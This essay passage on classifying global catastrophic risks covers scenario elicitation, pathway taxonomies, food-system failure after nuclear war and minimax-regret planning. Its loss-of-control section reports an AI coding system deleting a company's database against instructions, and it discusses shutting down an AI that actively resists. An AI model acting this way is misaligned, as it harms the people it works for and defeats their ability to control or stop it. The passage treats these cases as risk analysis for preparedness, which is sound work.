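Beard, Rowe and Fox recommend more use of structured methods, in which experts give estimates, read each other's reasons, and revise. They rate these methods above simple surveys for rigour and handling uncertainty, but below them for ease of use. Such methods should help with mistakes that another expert can spot, like probabilities that add up to 150%. They do little about partition dependence if every expert works from the same list of categories, because the experts will then discuss how to divide the probability among those categories without questioning the list.

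### What scenarios are good for

Planners can fairly answer that they never meant scenarios to produce probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that scenarios can usefully stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, or set bounds on its probability. They warned against using scenarios as the main tool for estimating likelihood.

Ignoring possibilities is also a common mistake. When people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the right answer, the ranges often miss it far more than 10% of the time. In 1993, the decision researcher Paul Schoemaker reported that students generally gave wider ranges after constructing scenarios than they had before. He argued that scenarios counter one bias with another, because the detail that makes an unlikely story too believable also gets people to take seriously possibilities they had dismissed.

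Beard, Rowe and Fox describe how David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people. The specialists disputed that this could ever happen. Manheim asked them for a fundamental reason why not, and had them work out what properties such a disease would need. They then gave useful estimates that were reasonably close to one another. One specialist still thought the outcome impossible, but could now give a reason that others could examine, namely that public health measures would always be enough to stop the disease.

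Some evidence suggests that scenario work can also improve forecasts. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes a tournament that trained some forecasters in scenario development and others in probabilistic reasoning, for less than an hour a year. He calls the training a rare exception, since teaching people about their biases usually does little good. But the scenario course taught forecasters that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%, and the questions were about events that would soon be settled, so forecasters could find out when they had been wrong. Scenarios about the next million years don't automatically meet either condition.

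Whether scenarios bring a person nearer the truth depends on where they start. Suppose someone gives a permanent dystopia 1% because they have never thought about it. If the three-category list influences them with a $w$ of 0.4, their answer rises to about 14%. The new answer is more accurate if the evidence supports a figure above roughly 7.5%, the midpoint between the two answers, and less accurate if it supports a lower one. For people who start by giving a real danger almost no chance, the benefit of considering more outcomes should therefore outweigh the distortion. That benefit should be greatest when the scenarios diverge and planners want a list of things to prepare for, which they can use without any percentages.

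Categories should distort judgements more than they help when people already take all the outcomes seriously, know little about their relative likelihood, and work from a list that divides the bad futures more finely than the good ones. A specialist estimating the chance of permanent dystopia fits this description fairly well, and will also never get feedback on the estimate's accuracy to learn from.

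## Which classifications help in choosing what to do?

Pathway classifications are more promising than outcome categories for choosing what to do, because they sort catastrophes by how they start, spread and get past people's defences. A government couldn't decide what to do about permanent dystopia from an accurate probability alone. An outcome category describes what people could lose, but the remedy might be crop research, a safer missile system or stronger courts.

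One disaster is enough to compare the main classifications. Suppose a faulty early-warning system reports an attack that isn't happening, and a nuclear power launches its missiles in reply. Cities burn, soot blocks sunlight for several years, and harvests fail around the world. The result could be extinction, a collapse, a rationing authority that never gives up its powers, or a slow recovery.

### What breaks, and how the damage travels

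*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes a catastrophe by three components. The first is the critical system it disrupts, meaning anything whose failure could seriously reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. These systems range from the Earth's chemical cycles through human cells and organs to food supply and health care. The second is how the damage spreads across the world, which may be through natural processes such as wind, human networks such as air travel, or things that copy themselves, such as viruses and ideas. The third is the failure to prevent or limit the damage, by individuals, by institutions, or by states that can't cooperate.

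In the example, the food system fails, the atmosphere carries the soot, and institutions have neither made the missiles safe nor prepared for the famine. An asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption would start differently but could also block the sun and starve people. Avin and colleagues therefore suggest that foods that don't depend on sunlight may deserve more attention than they seem to when researchers study each hazard separately.

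A planner who considers only one hazard can undervalue a measure that helps against several. In a made-up example, the expected famine deaths this century are 10 million from nuclear war, 5 million from eruptions and 1 million from asteroids. Disarmament that cuts the first figure by 60% saves 6 million people, while alternative foods that prevent half the deaths in every case save 8 million. A planner who considered only nuclear war would credit the foods with saving 5 million and prefer disarmament. The comparison ignores cost and leaves out the people killed directly by the bombs, whom only disarmament would save. Avin and colleagues warn that helping against several risks doesn't automatically make a measure a priority.

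Food production can also fail when sunlight is normal. Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide?*, distinguish the loss of sunlight from the loss of infrastructure, which a solar storm or a coordinated cyberattack might cause by shutting down electricity grids. Farmers would then lose fertiliser, storage and transport. The distinction matters for planning because people could convert paper mills and breweries to make food in a dark year, but these would be little use without power.

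*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines whether the United States could start producing food without outdoor crops before its existing supplies ran out. It assumes that trade has stopped but infrastructure is undamaged, to study the loss of farming by itself. A nuclear war would damage infrastructure too. Trade could also be the only thing that fails. About two thirds of countries are net food importers, according to *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, which considers how growing food in and around a city could help.

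Avin and colleagues' scheme is least developed on failures of prevention, the part people would most want to use. They map eight hazards onto critical systems and ways of spreading, but leave out failures of prevention because including them would split each hazard into many finer cases. Those cases can need different remedies. For example, a pandemic that starts because nobody paid for veterinary surveillance needs a different remedy from one that starts when a pathogen escapes from a laboratory.

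### Weaknesses that people choose to keep

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, pay more attention to why people are easy to harm. They write risk as a product:

$$\text{risk} = \text{hazard} \times \text{vulnerability} \times \text{exposure}$$

Risk can be described as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. An earthquake is a hazard, weak buildings are a vulnerability, and putting those buildings in an earthquake zone creates the exposure. The factors have no units, so the formula can't be used for calculation, but it is a reminder that people can reduce a risk without changing the hazard.

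Liu and colleagues then sort vulnerabilities by how people came to have them. The food example contains all four of their types:

- Ontological vulnerabilities come with being human. People need to eat regularly.
- Passive ones come from neglecting to act. Governments have invested too little in alternative foods.
- Active ones are side effects of what people do. Much of the world depends on a few staple crops, grown as monocultures.
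- Intended ones serve a purpose. Some nuclear forces are ready to launch on a warning that may be false.

This is the most useful part of the scheme, because the types need different remedies. Money can fill a gap in research, but it won't end launch-on-warning. The states that use launch-on-warning have accepted some risk of an accident in return for readiness, so somebody would have to persuade them that they can deter an attack more safely, or with weapons that couldn't cause a nuclear winter.

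A "boring apocalypse" is a collapse without a spectacular hazard. For example, fish stocks might shrink, farmers might clear the forests, and a disease might spread through a staple crop that is nearly identical everywhere. Exporting countries might keep their grain at home in bad years, and eventually an ordinary drought could bring down several governments. A five-year food reserve designed for a nuclear winter would only postpone such a collapse. Liu and colleagues think slow collapses like this may be more likely than sudden ones, though they offer no estimate. They also worry that a simple technical fix could give politicians an excuse to do nothing more. A government with a food reserve might feel less pressure to take its missiles off alert.

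Two people could easily classify the same weakness differently. Liu and colleagues admit that the line between active and passive institutional vulnerability is thin, and they suggest that the internet and energy markets might count as exposures instead of vulnerabilities. Such disagreements are a bigger problem for counting cases than for finding things to fix.

### Three chances to stop it

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide a catastrophe by when people could stop it. Prevention keeps it from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. If $c$ is the chance that a risk gets past prevention, $g$ the chance that it then gets past response, and $e$ the chance that it then gets past resilience, the probability of extinction is

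$$p = c \cdot g \cdot e$$

Halving any of the three factors halves $p$. With invented values of 10%, 40% and 1%, $p$ is 0.04%. Reducing $e$ from 1% to 0.5% would halve $p$, while reducing $c$ from 10% to 9.5% would lower it by only a twentieth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which factor people can halve the most times with the money they have.

Suppose the first halving costs $3 billion for $c$, $2 billion for $g$ and $1 billion for $e$, and that each further halving of the same factor costs four times as much as the last. A budget of $1 billion should all go to resilience. A budget of $6 billion can halve each factor once, which cuts $p$ to an eighth, while spending it all on resilience would buy only two halvings and cut $p$ to a quarter. This is the argument for defence in depth, and it applies mainly to large budgets. It also has exceptions. For example, little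 could stop a large asteroid strike from becoming a global catastrophe once it had happened, so money for that danger should go to prevention and resilience.

The scheme also separates different kinds of nuclear war. One that starts with a false alarm is an accident in origin. It becomes global through "leverage", because a few people's decisions do enormous damage in one step, and it ends by ruining the habitat that people need for growing food. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues contrast this with a conventional war that escalates to nuclear weapons. In that case the survivors have enough to eat but never rebuild, and much later they die in another catastrophe that an advanced civilisation could easily have avoided. Better warning systems would help most in the first case, and preserving technical knowledge would help most in the second.

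The table lists what each scheme suggests for the food failure. Some entries come from the papers, and the others apply the papers' categories to the example.

| Scheme | What the user looks for | Measures it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Avin and colleagues | The system that fails, how the failure spreads, and why nobody stops it | Foods that need no sunlight, which also help after an eruption; disarmament; independent checks on the agencies that run the missiles |
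| Liu and colleagues | Weaknesses, and whether anyone wants to keep them | More varied staple crops; funding for alternative foods; an end to launch-on-warning; weapons that can't cause a nuclear winter |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | The stage at which people could still stop it | More reliable warning systems; direct lines between leaders to halt a war after the first launch; food stores and self-sufficient refuges |

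Aird calls the last scheme probably the most useful of the pathway classifications he collected. That seems right for dividing a budget, since the scheme's stages happen in order and each raises an obvious question about cost. But Liu and colleagues' scheme is better for finding out why a cheap measure hasn't been taken.

The formula for $p$ covers only extinction, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explicitly set other existential catastrophes aside. A refuge that keeps a thousand people alive would not free billions from a permanent tyranny. Some of these other catastrophes may have no starting event. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how a local AI failure becomes global if it spreads and the barriers against it fail, but they add that people could gradually lose power without any such incident. In that case, an emergency team that waits for an incident might never respond.

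### Grading the loss of control

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (November 2025), by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tries to connect degrees of severity to preparation. "Loss of control" means roughly that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, but official definitions disagree about how serious this has to be. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of it, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They proposed three degrees:

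- In a deviation, an AI system does limited damage and people can easily stop it. One of their examples is a coding system that deleted a company's database against instructions.
- Bounded loss of control causes great harm, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The line between the first two is about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from an American assessment of national risks. Eight of the twelve scenarios were bounded and four were strict.

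Stix and colleagues plot the scenarios by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm, but they use the same economic estimate for both. A disaster that did its damage quickly and then ended would therefore score the same as a slower one that nobody could stop, if the total damage was equal. That difference is important in a scheme about control. They also leave out gradual human disempowerment because it is so uncertain, although it's the outcome in which people might permanently lose control without dying.

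Their practical advice depends less on the degree of loss of control than on the pathway to it. They recommend examining where an organisation uses an AI system, limiting the tools the system can reach, and giving it only the permissions it needs for the task. They give the same advice for bounded and strict loss of control. The degrees help people agree on which incidents are serious, but are much less help in deciding how to respond.

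Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, builds on the idea of a taxonomy by linking its categories more closely to responses. If an AI system is actively resisting, he recommends escalating in planned steps, from isolating the system to shutting down networks and, at the extreme, power supplies. If the problem is an accident among many interacting systems, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on stock exchanges.

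Such a shutdown could itself cause a global food failure. Gruetzemacher therefore makes food supply one of his priorities for resilience, and argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know people can survive it. A pathway scheme that began with the rogue AI and ended with the shutdown would leave out the food failure.

### Finding out where a plan fails

Most planners don't know which of these disasters is coming. Robust decision-making, a method associated with Robert Lempert of the RAND Corporation, is designed for that situation. Analysts begin with a plan and test it in many simulated futures, rather than predicting the future and choosing the best plan for it. They look for the conditions that make the plan fail, revise it to deal with them, and test it again.

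Suppose a government plans to convert its paper mills and breweries into food factories after a catastrophe. The plan works in most simulations of volcanic winters but fails whenever the electricity is off for more than a month, so the government adds food stores and generators. The new plan works during blackouts but fails when one ministry controls all the food and refuses to hold elections, so the government divides the stores among the regions. The government has used the scenarios to find faults in its plan without having to estimate how likely each scenario is.

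The government must still eventually choose between plans. The invented scores below show how well three plans do in a world prone to collapse, a world prone to lock-in, and a benign world. Higher is better, and the scale has no upper limit.

| Option | Prone to collapse | Prone to lock-in | Benign | Average | Average with lock-in counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | 9 | 2 | 5 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
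| Resilience | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Institutional reform | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6.5 |

If the three worlds count equally, resilience and reform tie. If somebody then splits the lock-in world into "religious tyranny" and "secular tyranny", with identical scores for both, reform moves ahead because lock-in now counts twice, even though the split adds no information. Splitting a category can shift people's probability judgements, and here it changes the decision directly.

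Regret avoids this problem. An option's regret in a given world is the gap between its score and the best score any option gets in that world. In the world prone to collapse, central control scores 9 and reform scores 4, so reform has a regret of 5.

| Option | Prone to collapse | Prone to lock-in | Benign | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | 0 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Resilience | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
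| Institutional reform | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Under the minimax regret rule, the best choice is resilience, the option whose largest regret is smallest. Copying the lock-in column doesn't change this, because repeating a number in a row doesn't change the row's largest number.

Minimax regret protects a decision against duplicated worlds, but its ranking depends on which options are in the table. Suppose somebody proposes abolishing all emergency powers, and this scores 1, 12 and 3. This raises the best score in the lock-in world from 8 to 12. The largest regrets become 10 for central control, 6 for resilience, 5 for reform and 8 for the new proposal. Reform now ranks above resilience, although neither of their scores has changed and nobody will adopt the new proposal. An official who wanted reform could therefore get it chosen by adding an extreme option.

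### Can anyone avoid judging probabilities?

One common objection is that robust methods hide judgements of probability instead of removing them. The table supports this. Let $x$ be the chance of the world prone to collapse and $y$ the chance of the world prone to lock-in. Resilience has the highest expected score only if

$$\frac{1+y}{4} < x < 2y$$

If $y$ is 20%, then $x$ must lie between 30% and 40%. If $y$ is below one in seven, no value of $x$ works. So a planner who chooses resilience but declines to discuss probabilities is acting like somebody with fairly specific beliefs about them. Somebody must also judge which worlds are too far-fetched to include, because minimax regret gives a far-fetched world as much influence as a likely one.

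Defenders of the method reply that it is meant for deep uncertainty, in which people don't know the probabilities or can't agree on them. They argue that an average calculated from probabilities nobody believes is no better justified than a rule that uses none. Minimizing regret also gives a guarantee that averaging doesn't. Resilience falls at most 2 points short of the best option in each of the three worlds, so its expected shortfall can't exceed 2 points, whatever the probabilities are. People with very different fears could therefore settle for it. For example, someone who puts $x$ at 50% and $y$ at 10% would prefer central control, with an expected score of 6.7, but would expect to lose only 0.6 points by accepting resilience.

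The reply successfully defends compromise, but it doesn't show that planners can do without probabilities. The method is probably most useful for finding out which judgements matter. In this case, anyone choosing between central control and resilience only has to decide whether the world prone to collapse is more than twice as likely as the one prone to lock-in. That is hard, but easier than agreeing on a probability for each world.

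### Remedies that cause another disaster

Outcome categories are useful in such a table because they keep different failures in separate columns. Suppose the planners had merged collapse and lock-in into a single "catastrophe" column and averaged the scores. Central control would get 5.5, resilience 6.5 and reform 6. These similar scores would hide the fact that central control protects best against one disaster and worst against the other. The imagined world government that prevents bioterrorism but imposes lasting authoritarian control involves the same trade-off, which a count of extinction risks alone would miss. The scores still depend on somebody's values, as Cremer and Kemp would point out, but separate columns let people see which score they are disputing.

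Surveillance is another remedy that can create new risks, since a system built to stop engineered pandemics could also serve a tyrant. Liu and colleagues add that AI-enhanced surveillance might reveal the hidden weapons on which nuclear deterrence depends, which could make war more likely. They borrow the medical term "iatrogenesis", meaning harm caused by the healer, for such remedies.

Measures against a single outcome can conflict too. Jehn and colleagues reviewed 152 documents on what makes places resilient to global catastrophes and found no place resilient to all of them. Australia did well against the widest range but would still need trade and international cooperation. Isolation protects an island from a pandemic but can leave it short of imported fuel or medicine.

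Their review also gives some reason to doubt the 9 for central control in the world prone to collapse. In the cold period that began around the year 536, which researchers have used as an analogue for nuclear winter, societies with broad political participation and shared authority tended to cope better. During the Covid-19 pandemic, more democratic island nations had fewer deaths. This evidence is thin, since the review includes any factor that a single source linked to resilience, and neither event was comparable to a nuclear war. But if it holds, protecting people from famine may require concentrating less power than frightened governments will assume.

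Whoever controls the only food in a famine can make people obey without surveillance. A plan for the false-alarm war should therefore specify who controls the grain and who can remove them, as well as how much to store. Regional stores with separate managers might waste more food than one national reserve, and some managers would probably steal. But the separate stores would make it harder for a single official to turn a few years of rationing into permanent rule.
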